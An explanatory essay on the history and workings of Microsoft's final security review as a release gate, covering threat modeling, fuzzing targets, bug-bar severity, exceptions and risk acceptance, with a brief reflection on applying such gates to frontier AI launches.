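# Microsoft's final security review as a release gate, and what it offers for AI launch decisions

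## Why Microsoft began to hold products back for security, 2002 to 2004

Microsoft ran a final security review on its software in the months before release to decide whether a product was secure enough to ship. A central security team carried out the review with help from the engineers who had built the product. Microsoft held the first one, on Windows Server 2003, in late 2002 and early 2003. In 2004 it made the review compulsory for most of its software. The review was the last check before release in the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), Microsoft's mandatory set of security tasks for each stage of building software. Much of the early record comes from *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005), in which two Microsoft managers who designed the process describe its tasks and how the company came to adopt them.

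A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets an attacker make software do something its owner does not want. In 2001, the Code Red worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, used vulnerabilities in Microsoft's web server to infect more than 300,000 computers, according to eWeek. A *threat model* is a document that lists what a system must protect, how someone could attack it, and how to counter each attack. An online shop's threat model might list customers' card numbers as what to protect, theft of the database that holds them as the attack, and encryption as the defense.

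*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all planned protections are in place. A team may test its photo viewer for months and still ship it knowing that a malformed picture it never tried could let an attacker in. An *exception*, or waiver, is recorded permission to miss a security requirement. For example, a team may be allowed to build one component with an old compiler because the new one breaks customers' add-ons. A *release gate* is a point that a product may not pass until it meets stated conditions or someone with authority waives them. In Lipner and Howard's example, a team updating a heavily attacked product decides not to ship until the new version has gone some time without an outsider reporting a vulnerability that affects it.

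### From advice to a work stoppage

Microsoft had security specialists before it made security review a condition of release. Lipner says in *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that the company set up its Secure Windows Initiative in early 2000 (Howard remembers 2001). The plan was for two or three people to read all the code in Windows, find the security bugs and file them for repair. Lipner later called this "completely naive" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. The group turned to teaching and consulting instead. Howard reports in *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative* that it trained more than 3,000 product staff in a year, answered over 50 emailed questions a day, and could help a product team list 20 to 40 threats in a two-hour meeting. This work was advisory, and nothing in Howard's account suggests that the group could stop a release.

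In 2001, the Code Red and Nimda worms struck Microsoft products, and the research firm Gartner, which seldom advises clients against a particular product, told companies to stop using Microsoft's web server (Williams, 2021, *Secure Software Lifecycle*). That autumn, the team behind .NET, Microsoft's new platform for building applications, asked Howard to look at some security bugs it had found. The findings were serious enough that the team paused development, trained everyone and looked for more bugs, Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022). According to Lipner, the .NET group decided to work only on security until it had reduced the rate of vulnerabilities enough to ship. This was a rough form of release gate, though the team both set the condition and judged when it had been met.

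Lipner's group wanted to do the same with Windows, which had close to nine thousand people, compared with between one and two thousand for the .NET effort. Glenn Pittaway, a Microsoft security director whom SecurityWeek quoted years later, said that colleagues at first thought doing this with Windows was "a ridiculous idea". But by the end of December 2001 the group had a plan, a schedule and the agreement of fairly senior managers.

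On January 15, 2002, Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, sent every full-time employee a memo titled "Trustworthy computing". The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reproduces it in full. Gates wrote that computing should become as available, reliable and secure as electricity, water and the telephone. When the company had to choose between adding features and resolving security issues, he wrote, "we need to choose security". He also announced that the Windows division would soon undergo an intensive review.

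Managers had approved the Windows stoppage the month before this memo, so the dates do not quite support later accounts, which often treat the memo as the cause of everything that followed. The memo probably did spread the idea beyond Windows. Lipner told Stevenson that security work in every development group "simply wouldn't have happened" without the initiative that Gates announced. But the memo established few controls. Gates named no reviewer, set no standard that a product had to reach, and did not say who would decide when a product manager and a security engineer disagreed. The Register's writer suspected a public-relations exercise, which was a fair suspicion from the text alone.

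### The security pushes of 2002

In the last week of January 2002, about four people trained some 8,500 Windows staff, filling a 950-seat room ten times. From February 1, everyone in the Windows division stopped all work except security. Microsoft called this a "security push", a period in which a whole product team stops feature work and looks only for security problems.

The teams began with threat models and checked whether the product countered each threat. They then reviewed code, attacked their own software, and searched the design for features they could switch off by default or run with fewer privileges. They used the threat models to decide what to examine first. Sample code went to the top of the list, although it does not run as part of Windows, because outside developers copy it into their own programs with as few changes as possible. Lipner's group also built a database so that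 an individual developer would sign off on each file in Windows. By the end of March the division knew which changes it needed, and people returned to ordinary development to make them.

The exercise was disorderly. Lipner told Infosecurity Magazine that the organisers stayed one step ahead of the developers throughout and that their threat-modelling methods were "immature and pretty awful". One of the biggest mistakes, in his view, was trying to turn ordinary developers into penetration testers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

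The halt also lasted longer than planned. Cherry (2002), in *Security Coding Halt, New Hires*, reported in February that Microsoft had suspended development of Windows .NET Server, later sold as Windows Server 2003, for one month. Gates said in July, as quoted in CRN's *Gates Issues Security Progress Report*, that the company had expected the halt to last 30 days, but that it took nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million. Fisher (2002), in *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*, attributes most, but not all, of that sum to the halt. In January 2003, Datamation's *Microsoft Promises a More Secure 2003* reported ten weeks, $200 million and some 11,000 engineers, figures that probably include other products. The teams for Visual Studio .NET, SQL Server, Exchange Server, Commerce Server and Office had each stopped for one to two months between March and July.

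The pushes came late in development because the products were nearly finished when Microsoft decided to act. The teams had only a few weeks to do work that belonged at the design stage. Lipner and Howard came to think that a late push was useful anyway, because it let reviewers see the finished code along with old code that nobody had changed for that version. But Howard writes in *How Do They Do It?* that a push alone cannot build security into a product, and that reviews get worse when a team squeezes too many of them into too short a time.

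### The first review, and the mandate of 2004

A security push also left each product team to judge its own work. In his talk slides, *The Security Development Lifecycle*, Lipner (2010) lists the remedy as an "audit", an independent review to look for what the push had missed. The Secure Windows Initiative team carried out that audit for Windows Server 2003 in late 2002 and early 2003, and it became the first final security review.

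Lipner and Howard say that the review significantly changed the product's default configuration, the set of features switched on when a customer installs it, but they do not list the changes. It is less clear whether the review also delayed the product. In September 2002 Lipner still expected a release late that year, and Microsoft missed that date. In January 2003 Mike Nash, who ran the company's security business unit, told reporters that Microsoft was taking its time because customers wanted fewer vulnerabilities before products shipped. A company has reason to give a flattering explanation for a late product, and Nash did not say how much of the extra time went to security. It is clearer that Microsoft was now willing to give security as a public reason for not shipping.

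Microsoft moved from a single review to a standing rule in 2004. According to Lipner's slides, his group told executives that attacks were continuing, that the pushes had brought quick improvement, and that the largest gains would come from attention to security at the design stage, which a push came too late to provide. He found agreement "surprisingly easy in retrospect", since everyone in the room had seen the damage a worm could do. The meeting ended early, and by Lipner's account Steve Ballmer, then chief executive, said that "we're going to do this, and we're not going to discuss it anymore".

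The SDL took effect on July 1, 2004. Lipner concedes that the first version was "pretty rough", and his group revised it every six months. In March 2005, Lipner and Howard were still writing that the SDL "is becoming mandatory". The first products to go through the whole process from inception to release, including Visual Studio 2005 and SQL Server 2005, were not released until that November. For about the first year, therefore, the final security review was applied to projects that had begun under older practices.

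### Which software the mandate covered

A product fell under the SDL if Microsoft expected any one of three things of it:

- that people would use it to process personal or sensitive information;
- that a business or other organisation, including a school, a government body or a charity, would use it;
- that it would connect to the Internet or run on some other network.

Howard told Naraine (2005), in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, that the conditions covered about 90 percent of the products Microsoft shipped. The rest was stand-alone software that met none of them, and Lipner and Howard give the example of "The Magic School Bus", a series of games for very young children. The only requirement for exempt products was that they not weaken the security of the operating system they ran on.

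The rule applied to products based on where customers would use them and what data they would handle, regardless of their size or sophistication. It therefore covered a small utility that listened on a network but not an elaborate offline game for small children.

By 2012 Microsoft had extended the list to software that downloads its own updates, software that accepts data from unauthenticated sources, and anything that targets or attracts children of 13 and under. Children's products had earlier been the example of exempt software. Updates to existing products also had to comply, but a service pack (a bundle of fixes) had to meet current requirements only in its new features, so old code could stay in a product without meeting newer rules.

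### A reviewer outside the product team

Under the SDL, the Secure Windows Initiative team became Microsoft's central security team. It wrote and updated the SDL, trained engineers, investigated vulnerabilities that outsiders reported, and carried out the final security reviews. It also assigned each product a security advisor, known inside Microsoft as a "security buddy", who followed the project from its first plans to release.

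Lipner and Howard wanted the team to be small relative to the engineering staff. Its advisors would help product teams solve their own problems, so that the people who wrote the software stayed responsible for its security. The final review was an exception, because its purpose was to have someone outside the product team judge the product.

The team belonged to Microsoft but not to the product group it reviewed. Lipner and Howard preferred this to hiring consultants because they thought reviewers must be available often during design and product teams must trust them with sensitive technical and business information. They do not discuss the obvious weakness that the same team wrote the rules, coached the engineers in following them and then ruled on the result. For Windows Server 2003, it was auditing gaps in a security push it had organised itself. Such a reviewer knows the product well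 but has some stake in finding that its own advice worked.

### Why it needed support from the top

Lipner and Howard argue that the security pushes would have been much more difficult without active support from top management, because they upset product teams' plans, staffing and schedules. Elsewhere, Howard goes further and calls the commitment of Gates and Ballmer critical, and in an interview that Microsoft (2005) published he puts executive commitment first among the elements of the SDL, ahead of training and tools. This is probably because a delay hurts a product manager immediately, through missed dates and idle staff, while the benefit is avoiding an attack that may never have happened and would have fallen mainly on customers. A security team of modest size has little leverage over the manager unless the manager knows that senior executives will support the team.

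Both men ran the programme and had reason to speak well of their superiors, so their word alone should not settle the matter. The history partly supports them. The .NET group stopped work in 2001, before Gates had issued any company-wide order, which suggests that a team that wants to stop can do so with little help from senior managers. But the practice was extended to teams that had not volunteered only after approval by senior managers, a memo from Gates and a ruling from Ballmer.

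A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The company that builds one faces the same kind of decision Microsoft faced with Windows Server 2003: whether to release it, repair it first, or release it with a known shortfall that someone has agreed to answer for. It is unclear whether a similar gate can govern that launch. Microsoft's reviewers knew what to look for because they had years of catalogued flaws, and their executives had watched the worms spread and were prepared to ship late. Reviewers of a frontier model may not be able to count on either advantage.

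## What the final security review checked, and in what order

In a final security review, the central security team mostly checked work that the product team had already done. Lipner and Howard considered it infeasible for reviewers to find every remaining vulnerability. In a simplified guide to the SDL for outside developers, Microsoft (2010) ruled out using the review to attack the product and patch whatever broke, or to catch up on security work the product team had skipped.

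Microsoft changed the review between 2004 and 2012, and its published descriptions differ on several points. The most detailed is its 2012 guidance, which follows the process of Microsoft's own product groups phase by phase. Microsoft warned readers not to take this as the exact process behind every product, so the guidance is good evidence of the rules but weaker evidence of how strictly reviewers applied them.

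### Threat models came first

A product team could not finish its design phase without a threat model. Microsoft's *Phase 2*, the design chapter of the 2012 guidance, lists what each model had to contain. The team drew a diagram of the software and marked its *trust boundaries*, the places where data passes between parts that trust each other to different degrees. For each part that touched a boundary, the team then listed threats under six headings:

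- spoofing, or pretending to be another person or machine;
- tampering with data;
- repudiation, or denying an action that nobody can prove;
- information disclosure;
- denial of service, or making the software unusable;
- elevation of privilege, or gaining more rights than the owner granted.

Microsoft called the scheme STRIDE, after the initials. The team also had to give a countermeasure for every threat, state its assumptions and list the outside software it relied on. In an online shop, for example, one trust boundary lies between the customer's browser and the shop's server. Under tampering, the team might list a customer who changes the price in an order before sending it. The countermeasure is for the server to look up the price itself.

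At least one developer, one tester and one program manager had to approve each threat model. None of them needed to be a security specialist, although the security advisor held a separate design review for the riskier parts of a project. The threat models had to cover old code and code from other companies as well as new features, because the old code may date from before developers knew much about software security.

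A threat model that was accurate at the design stage could be wrong a year later. Microsoft cautioned in its 2010 guide that finished applications often differ a great deal from their specifications. Teams therefore revisited their threat models during the security push, once the features were complete. Microsoft's *Phase 4*, the chapter on testing, says that teams with no threat models by then should write them at the very start of the push. This exception weakens the rule that teams could not finish the design stage without a threat model. A late model can still show testers where to look, but by then the team has built the product, and changing its design takes far more work.

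The final security review could not begin until the team had completed its earlier security milestones. Microsoft's *Phase 5*, the release chapter, lists three: in-depth bug reviews, threat model reviews, and runs of every tool that the SDL required. When the review began, the advisor reread the threat models to check that they were complete and up to date, and that the team had identified and countered every known threat.

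Lipner and Howard report that the central security team ranked threat modeling as the most important part of the SDL. They argue that bug counts understate its value because a good model prevents some bugs from being created, but they add that a model achieves nothing if the team does not act on it. A threat model also helped the advisor conducting the review, who could use its list of threats and countermeasures to ask for the test that showed each countermeasure working. Without that list, the advisor would have had to work out in a few weeks everything that could go wrong with an unfamiliar product. The advisor still had to notice any threat missing from the list because nobody on the team had thought of it.

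### Tests with a number attached

Some of the work due before the review had numerical targets, including *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program large amounts of malformed data to see whether it fails. By 2012, a team building desktop software had to run at least 500,000 malformed inputs through each component that read files. At least 250,000 of those runs had to come after the last fault serious enough to require a fix, so a team that found such a fault on run 450,000 had to continue to at least run 700,000. Each component that read network traffic had to handle 100,000 malformed packets without error.

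An advisor could check targets like these from a log, without judging whether the team had tested "enough". Meeting them does not prove that a component is safe. Lipner and Howard acknowledge that fuzzing runs for a limited number of cycles and may miss bugs, though in their experience a practical amount of fuzzing usually turned up some worth finding.

Teams also had to complete the security push before the review. By 2012 Microsoft advised them to aim for three weeks and extend the push if necessary. Teams left repairs until after the push. Microsoft warned that rushing the push would cause problems or delays in the final review, which is plausible because reviewers could still find the flaws that the team had missed.

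Reviewers also needed to trust the records. In its 2010 guide, Microsoft recommended that a company keep threat models, tool results and other evidence in one tracking application. Developers could upload material but not use the functions reserved for advisors and testers. This made it harder for developers with a deadline to mark their own work as approved.

### The questionnaire and the old bugs

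According to Lipner and Howard, the review opened with a questionnaire for the product team and an interview with a member of the security team. Howard's examples of the questions include whether the component accepts connections from people who have not logged in, which network protocols the team fuzzed, and whether any code runs with the full rights of the operating system and, if so, why. Reviewers used the answers to decide where to spend their time, since a component that accepts connections from strangers deserves more attention than one that never uses a network.

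Reviewers then went through bugs that the product team had decided not to treat as security problems. Lipner and Howard describe a check on bugs first reported as security flaws that the team later ruled harmless. Howard describes a similar check on bugs marked "won't fix", to make sure none was a mislabeled security defect. In the 2012 guidance, the advisor looked at every security issue the team had deferred or rejected for the release.

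Reviewing decisions to dismiss reported flaws may have been one of the more valuable steps, because no code scanner can detect an unsound decision. A product manager who is short of time can fix a flaw or decide that it isn't really one. Reclassifying it takes a few seconds, and the database entry looks the same whether or not the reasoning was sound. Under this check, someone with no stake in the ship date read the reasoning. Microsoft advised teams to judge bugs by the reviewers' standard throughout the project, since otherwise the review could reopen many of them at once.

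The advisor also checked the results of the security tools, which the team should have run already. The advisor could recommend other tools, and the team might have to repeat a run if the results were inaccurate or unacceptable.

### Flaws in other people's products

Reviewers also collected vulnerabilities that people had found in earlier versions and in competitors' software, and asked the team how it had dealt with the whole category each one belonged to. Lipner and Howard emphasized newly reported vulnerabilities, which the team could not have known about when it wrote its threat models. For example, if a researcher had just shown that a competitor's mail program crashed on very long attachment names, the reviewer would ask how Microsoft's mail program handled them, and whether long subject lines or addresses caused the same problem.

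In 2005, Lipner and Howard treated this as a standard part of the review. Microsoft's 2010 guide makes it optional, perhaps because the guide was for outside companies, many of them with small security staffs.

### Why a productive penetration test was bad news

For a major new version, the review also included penetration testing, sometimes by outside contractors. Howard says the testers concentrated on high-risk components. Penetration testing is also optional in the 2010 guide, but a team that chose it had to resolve whatever the testers found before the advisor could approve the release.

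Lipner and Howard considered it a bad sign when penetration testers found many flaws. In a penetration test, a few skilled people attack a product for a limited time, and Lipner and Howard regarded threat models, code reviews, automated tools and fuzzing as much more thorough. If the testers still find many flaws, the more thorough methods have probably failed, and parts of the product that the testers never reached are likely to contain the same kinds of flaw. Repairing only the flaws the testers found would leave the others in place.

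They wrote that the correct response was to go back to the earlier stage and fix the cause, for example by improving training or tools. If testers find five places where a program copies data without checking its length, the team should search all of its code for other unchecked copies and find out why its scanning tool missed them. This is a lot of work so close to release, when a product manager least wants to hear that it is needed.

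A test that finds many flaws is strong evidence of a problem, but one that finds few may mean either that the product is sound or that the testers were unlucky or not very good. Lipner and Howard therefore seem right to have used the test as one of several signs of readiness.

### Which flaws a team had to fix

Reviewers judged individual flaws against the *bug bar*, a severity scale, set early in a project, for deciding which security flaws a team must repair before release. Sullivan (2010), in *Add a Security Bug Bar to Microsoft Team Foundation Server 2010*, explains why Microsoft adopted the bug bar. Under an earlier method called DREAD, the person who reported a flaw scored it from 1 to 10 on its potential damage, how reliably an attacker could reproduce it, how easily they could exploit it, how many users it affected and how easily someone could discover it. The flaw's rating was the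 average of the five scores.

Sullivan gives the example of a flaw in the administrators' page of a web application that would let an attacker read and alter the database. A developer scores it 5, 10, 2, 1 and 1, for an average of 3.8. A tester scores the same flaw 10 on every count. She knows that attackers have tools to automate the attack, and she thinks the page's address is easy to guess. The developer scores the damage 5 and the tester scores it 10, although they give exactly the same reason. The team would certainly have fixed the flaw if the tester had reported it, but Sullivan thinks there is a good chance that the product would have shipped with it if the developer had reported it first.

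The bug bar replaced these scores with a table. The person reporting a flaw chose its effect from the STRIDE headings and noted whether the flaw affected a server or a *client*, meaning software on a user's computer. They then chose a description of who could carry out the attack and how far its effects went, and read the severity from the table. In the version Sullivan built for Microsoft's project-tracking software, a team could raise the severity above the table's level but not lower it.

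Microsoft published a sample bug bar with four levels. The entries below come from it, in simpler words.

| Severity | On a server | On a user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | A stranger on the network can run any program on the server | An attacker can run a program on the computer after the user does no more than click a link in an e-mail |
| Important | One malicious network packet crashes the machine | The browser's address bar shows a different address from the site on display |
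| Moderate | A logged-in user can crash the mail server with a specially made message | Opening a document crashes the whole computer |
| Low | The server leaks random contents of its memory | Opening a web page crashes the browser, which the user can restart |

The severity of a crash depended heavily on who could cause it. If anyone on the network could crash a server badly enough that an administrator had to restart it, the flaw was Important. If the attacker had to log in first, the same crash was usually Moderate, partly because a login leaves a record of who did it. If the attacker had to log in and the server recovered soon after the attack stopped, the flaw was Low.

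The bug bar still left some room for judgment. In the sample table, permanently altering data on a server is Important in a common setup and Moderate in an unusual one, so Sullivan's developer and tester could still argue about how common the setup was for the flaw in the administrators' page. But both ratings are above Low, and under the internal standard that Sullivan describes, a team had to fix every security flaw above Low before release, so the argument would no longer have affected whether customers received the flaw.

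The drawback of this consistency was that a team could spend its last weeks repairing a flaw no attacker would have noticed, because the bar rated flaws by their possible effects, with little weight given to how hard they were to find. Microsoft was probably right to accept this, since the developer's low score in Sullivan's example was based largely on a guess about what attackers would notice.

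Microsoft's documents differ on which severity levels blocked a release. Sullivan says any flaw rated above Low did. An example in the 2010 guide for outside developers bars only Critical and Important flaws. Under the 2012 guidance, no product could pass the review with a known vulnerability at any level, even Low. Microsoft may have tightened the rule after 2010. Under the same guidance, however, teams were to log unresolved security issues and correct them in the next release, which is hard to reconcile with a complete ban. Sullivan's account is probably closer to actual practice, at least in 2010, because he was describing the working standard for Microsoft's own teams.

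Sullivan and the 2010 guide also agree that nobody should relax the bar once the project has set it. Sullivan argues that a close release date was no excuse, because an attacker will exploit a flaw however late the team found it. A bar that a team could lower in the last week would also have been of little use to the reviewers, because they would have been measuring the product against whatever it had achieved.

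### When the review took place

Lipner and Howard wrote in 2005 that the review took place two to six months before the software was complete, depending on the software's scope. The software had to be stable by then, with very few changes expected apart from security fixes. Otherwise customers would have received a different version from the one reviewed.

The 2012 guidance sets a later date, four to six weeks before release. The earlier document measures from the software's completion, which comes before release, so the gap between the two dates is even wider than it appears. Microsoft did not explain the change. One possible reason is that by 2012 teams had to complete more reviews at earlier milestones, which left less work for the final one. Products may also have had shorter schedules.

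Microsoft estimated that a review could take from a few days to six weeks, depending on the number of issues and how quickly the team could make changes. A six-week review that began at the later date, four weeks before the planned release, would overrun the release date by two weeks. The team also had to hand over all its information by a set date before the review, and Microsoft warned that missing this deadline could delay the result.

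### Three outcomes, and automatic failure

At the end of the review, the advisor either signed off on the product or gave the team a list of required changes. Microsoft's guidance describes three outcomes:

- **Pass.** The team had corrected every issue that the review identified, and the advisor certified that the product met all SDL requirements.
- **Pass with exceptions.** The team could not meet some requirement, but it and the advisor agreed on an acceptable compromise. The advisor listed the exceptions and certified everything else. The team then had to correct the remaining problems in the next release.
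- **Escalation.** The team had not met all the requirements and could not reach a compromise with the advisor. The advisor could not approve the product, and the product could not ship. The team had to correct what it could or take the dispute to senior executives.

The middle outcome helps explain why Lipner and Howard wrote that the review was "not simply a pass/fail exercise". They also wanted it to give top management a general picture of how well the product would withstand attack. But the review was still a gate, since a product had to complete it successfully before shipping, according to O'Reilly's *Stage 9*, the opening of the review chapter in Howard and Lipner's book about the SDL.

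Online services and internal business applications also needed a security score of B or above. The staff who operated the service and the team that wrote the software shared responsibility for the score, because a badly configured server can expose even a well-written program to attack.

A team could also fail immediately by not following the procedure. This happened if it left out required documentation, claimed, despite evidence to the contrary, that the SDL did not apply to its product, or falsely claimed to have passed and shipped without the proper sign-off. Microsoft always reported these cases to the product team's executives and to the executive in charge of security and privacy.

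Failing a team for a missing document made sense because the advisor relied almost entirely on the team's records and could not tell an unrecorded test from one that was never run. The rule also gave teams a reason to be candid, since a team that admitted a serious shortfall could still negotiate an exception, while one that hid it risked failing at once.

To do this job properly, the advisor had to be free from pressure by the product team. Microsoft's 2010 guide states that advisors must be free to report an unmet requirement without interference from the project. It also calls for advisors to have verifiable security expertise.

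Microsoft prepared for security problems even in products that passed the review cleanly. Before release, a product needed either an existing maintenance team that had agreed to handle security incidents or its own emergency plan. The plan had to name three to five engineers, three to five marketing staff and one or two managers, and someone had to be available at all hours. The company also archived the source code, threat models and other records so engineers could repair the product in a crisis even if the people who wrote it had left.

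### Betas could go out before the review

The gate applied to the final release. Microsoft's guidance allowed teams to give the public early test versions, including betas, before meeting the security requirements. But teams had to meet the privacy requirements before any public release, because even a test version can collect personal data from the people who try it.

A practical reason for releasing betas early was that reviewers needed stable software, and a beta is unfinished. The security push usually began around the start of beta testing. Because the push could change how the product behaved or which features it switched on by default, Microsoft recommended a final beta test review after the team had made all the resulting changes.

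As a result, people outside the company could be running software that no final review had covered. This is easy to defend when a beta goes to a few volunteers with spare machines, but harder when many people use it for their daily work, since an attacker can exploit a flaw in a beta just as well as one in the finished product. The guidance did not distinguish between betas by number of users.

### Which version of the rules applied

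Microsoft updated the SDL every January and July, while a large product could take years to build. Teams needed to know which rules their product would have to meet, especially when a new rule required a different compiler or testing tool. Microsoft therefore published new requirements three months before they took effect. A product normally had to meet the requirements in force on the day its team registered it for SDL review.

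A team could have abused this by registering early and then building to old rules for years. To prevent that, Microsoft required products to also meet any requirement that was more than a year old at release.

In Microsoft's example, a team registers a product in the first half of 2012 and ships it in the second half of 2013. Suppose it registers on March 1, 2012, and ships on October 1, 2013. Registration commits the team to the January 2012 rules. When the product ships, the July 2012 rules are fifteen months old, so the cap requires it to meet those as well. The January 2013 and July 2013 rules are only nine and three months old, so neither set applies. Microsoft gives the same answer, that the product must meet the rules for the second half of 2012.

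If the release slipped to February 2014, the January 2013 rules would be thirteen months old, and the product would have to meet them too. A delay could create extra work, which might cause further delay. The team would still have had plenty of notice, since Microsoft would normally have published those rules in October 2012.

A similar limit applied when a team registered several versions of a product at once. The second version had to meet the rules in force on the day the first one shipped, so the team could not use one early registration to avoid newer rules for the whole series.

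The security team could also add requirements at any time if a valuable new tool became available or the threats changed. Microsoft's 2010 guide called for an immediate revision whenever someone discovered a new type of vulnerability. Registration therefore protected a product team from routine updates, but not from changes prompted by a new kind of attack, even shortly before release.

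## Exceptions, escalation and who accepted the remaining risk

A product team that could not meet an SDL requirement had to ask its security advisor for an exception. Microsoft expected the request well before the final security review, preferably as soon as the team knew it would not meet the requirement. The advisor granted the exception if the overall security risk was tolerable and refused it otherwise.

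Asking for an exception early gave both sides more options. If a team asks a year before release to keep an old compiler for one component, the advisor might agree on condition that the component runs with fewer privileges, or the team might give the makers of incompatible add-ons time to update them. If the team asks during the final review, its only real options are to delay the product, remove the component or ship with the risk. The advisor is then under much more pressure to agree, because refusing would mean delaying the product or removing the component.

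Microsoft did not define "tolerable". An advisor could look up the severity of a single flaw in the bug bar, but Microsoft published no similar table for missed requirements. Two advisors could therefore have answered the same request differently, much as Sullivan's developer and tester scored the same flaw differently. Microsoft's guidance also contains no figures for how many requests advisors refused, so it is hard to tell how strict they were.

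### When the team and the advisor disagreed

If a team and its advisor could not reach a compromise, the team could take the dispute to executives. Teams typically did this because they had a business reason for not complying. The advisor and the team jointly wrote a report describing the security or privacy risk and the reason for escalating it. The report normally went to the executive in charge of the business unit and the executive responsible for security and privacy across the company.

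Suppose a team has promised a group of hospitals a new records program by June 1. The component that reads scanned documents has had 200,000 of its 500,000 required fuzzing runs, and the team wants to ship on time and finish the runs afterwards. The advisor refuses because hospitals receive scans from strangers all day. Their joint report would give the number of missing runs, what an attacker could do with a flaw those runs would have exposed, and the cost of a three-week delay. The executives could then delay the program, ship it without the scan reader, or ship it as it is.

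A joint report makes it harder for a product manager to play down the risk in a private account to a friendly superior. It also makes the advisor set out the business reason fairly. But two parties who must agree on a text may settle on mild wording, and Microsoft did not mention any place for the advisor to record a dissent.

Microsoft did not explain what happened if the two executives disagreed, or whether they could approve a product over the advisor's objection. They probably could overrule the advisor, since otherwise there would be little point in asking them to decide. But release also required the advisor to certify that the team had met the security requirements, and an overruled advisor could hardly certify work the team had not done. The most natural solution would have been for the advisor to list the executives' decision as an exception and certify everything else, though Microsoft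 did not say so.

### The ban on known vulnerabilities

Microsoft's 2012 guidance banned shipping with known vulnerabilities but allowed issues to be left to the next release. These rules are easier to reconcile if we separate a missed requirement from a known vulnerability. The team with the hospital program has missed a testing requirement, but nobody knows of a flaw in the scan reader. An exception would let the program ship with a higher chance of an unknown vulnerability, and the ban covered only known ones.

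The "security issues" that teams could leave for the next release are harder to explain. If someone knows how to attack a product, it has a known vulnerability in any ordinary sense of the term. Microsoft may have meant lesser problems, such as a missing second layer of defense behind a first layer that nobody had broken. If so, the label mattered a great deal, because a product manager who persuaded the advisor that a flaw was only an "issue" could ship on time.

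A strict ban may have made this temptation stronger. A team with a trivial flaw and a close release date could not openly ask to ship with it, so the easiest option was to argue that the flaw was not a vulnerability. The main protection was the reviewers' check on flaws the team had deferred or rejected. A rule that let teams ship with some flaws rated Low, as long as a manager signed for each one, might have produced more honest records.

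### Exceptions for Microsoft's internal applications

Microsoft had a separate procedure for the applications it used to run its own business. According to Mahdi's October 2005 blog post *State of Security*, there were more than 3,000 of these worldwide. Hundreds of teams built or supported them, and Microsoft had bought some from other companies. The Application Consulting & Engineering (ACE) Team reviewed the design of a new application, read its source code and reported any flaws to the team that built it. The application could go into use only after ACE signed off.

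Microsoft's security team did not insist that every flaw be fixed immediately, but the business could not simply refuse to fix one, according to Mahdi's *Risk Management in Information Security* (dated March 27, 2006 in Microsoft's index of the ACE blog). ACE gave each flaw one of four severity levels, which helped determine who had to sign an exception when a team did not fix it right away.

Mahdi listed four ways of dealing with a risk:

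- avoid it, for example by removing the feature that creates it;
- reduce it;
- transfer it to another component, team or application;
- accept it.

He thought a security group that pushed for avoidance in most cases was immature, and he preferred to help teams reduce their risks. One example was a filter ACE was then developing against SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary form. The filter could protect old or purchased applications that would be hard to rewrite. In another example, a team restricts a shared folder to the few people who need it instead of opening it to everyone who has logged in.

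If a risk remained, management in the sponsoring organization, the part of Microsoft responsible for the application, had to understand and accept it. There was usually a repair plan with a deadline, which also needed approval. Microsoft had called this a "GM Exception" because the organization's general manager signed it. By the time of Mahdi's post, the company had changed it to a "CIO Exception", after the chief information officer.

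Mahdi did not explain the change. He referred to Microsoft's CIOs in the plural, so the new signer was probably the CIO of one part of the company. That CIO would probably understand a software flaw better than a general manager, but might want the application running just as much.

Critical flaws also needed the approval of Microsoft's chief information security officer. A flaw was normally critical if it could affect all of Microsoft, other applications or the data center. Requiring a second approval for these flaws was sensible, because a manager who can reasonably accept a risk to her own department's records should not be able to accept a risk to another department's payroll on her own.

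Mahdi described the arrangement as a transfer of risk. ACE identified the risk, and the sponsoring organization's management took it on. A manager who accepts a residual risk and answers for it is its *risk owner*, although Microsoft's documents use job titles rather than this term. Making a business manager the risk owner gives the decision to someone who can usually also pay for the fix. But a security team may lose interest in a flaw once someone else has accepted the risk.

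ACE had some protection against this because a dedicated group within the team tracked exception requests, approvals and repairs. Microsoft's *Appendix V*, a 2012 list of lessons from its internal applications, recommends planning carefully how to track exceptions and keeping an up-to-date inventory of them. An inventory can show that five managers have each accepted a small risk on the same server, which nobody would notice by reading one request at a time.

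### Exceptions with an expiry date

According to Microsoft's *Security Development Lifecycle for Agile Development* (2009), an exception under the original SDL stayed valid for the life of the release, and some products went two or three years between releases. This did not suit teams that worked in *sprints*, periods of usually 15 to 60 days that could each end in a release, because some of them would have had to renew their exceptions every week.

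Microsoft let these teams ask for an exception lasting one sprint or a fixed time of up to six months. Each request had a severity level, with lower numbers for more serious exceptions, which needed more senior approvers. The advisor could raise or lower the severity by one level depending on how long the team wanted. In Microsoft's example, a team wants an exception from a severity 3 requirement, which a manager would normally approve. If the team asks for only two weeks, the advisor may lower the request to severity 4, which the team's own security champion, a member with security training, can approve. If it asks for the full six months, the advisor may raise the request to severity 2, which needs approval from senior management.

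Today Microsoft recommends a time limit on every exception. *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance*, one of its current pages on the SDL, concedes that no organization can always comply with its own security policies. One reason is that a stricter policy immediately puts some teams in breach, even though their software is no worse than the day before.

Under this procedure, a team that cannot comply in time records why it needs an exception, what it will do in the meantime to reduce the risk, how it plans to comply, and when the exception expires. The severity of the risk determines which level of management reviews the request. The organization tracks the exception until the team fixes the problem or the exception expires, and managers review it again if the risk changes. If the exception expires before the team finishes the fix, the team has to start the approval process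 again.

Microsoft wrote the page as advice for any organization, so it is weaker evidence of what the company's own managers sign. The record below is invented but uses the fields Microsoft recommends.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy missed | Every login must require a password and a one-time code |
| Application | The site where employees book business travel |
| Reason | The login software cannot ask for a code, and replacing it now would stop bookings during the busiest months |
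| Severity | Important: a thief with a stolen password could see an employee's trips and passport number |
| Interim measures | The site accepts logins only from the company's network and locks an account after five wrong passwords |
| Repair plan | Install new login software by May 15, test it for two weeks and switch over on June 1 |
| Expiry date | June 15 |
| Approval | The vice president responsible for travel, on February 1 |
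| Tracking | The security team checks progress on the first of each month |
| Earlier review | If someone breaks into another company through the same login software, or if the site begins to store payment cards |
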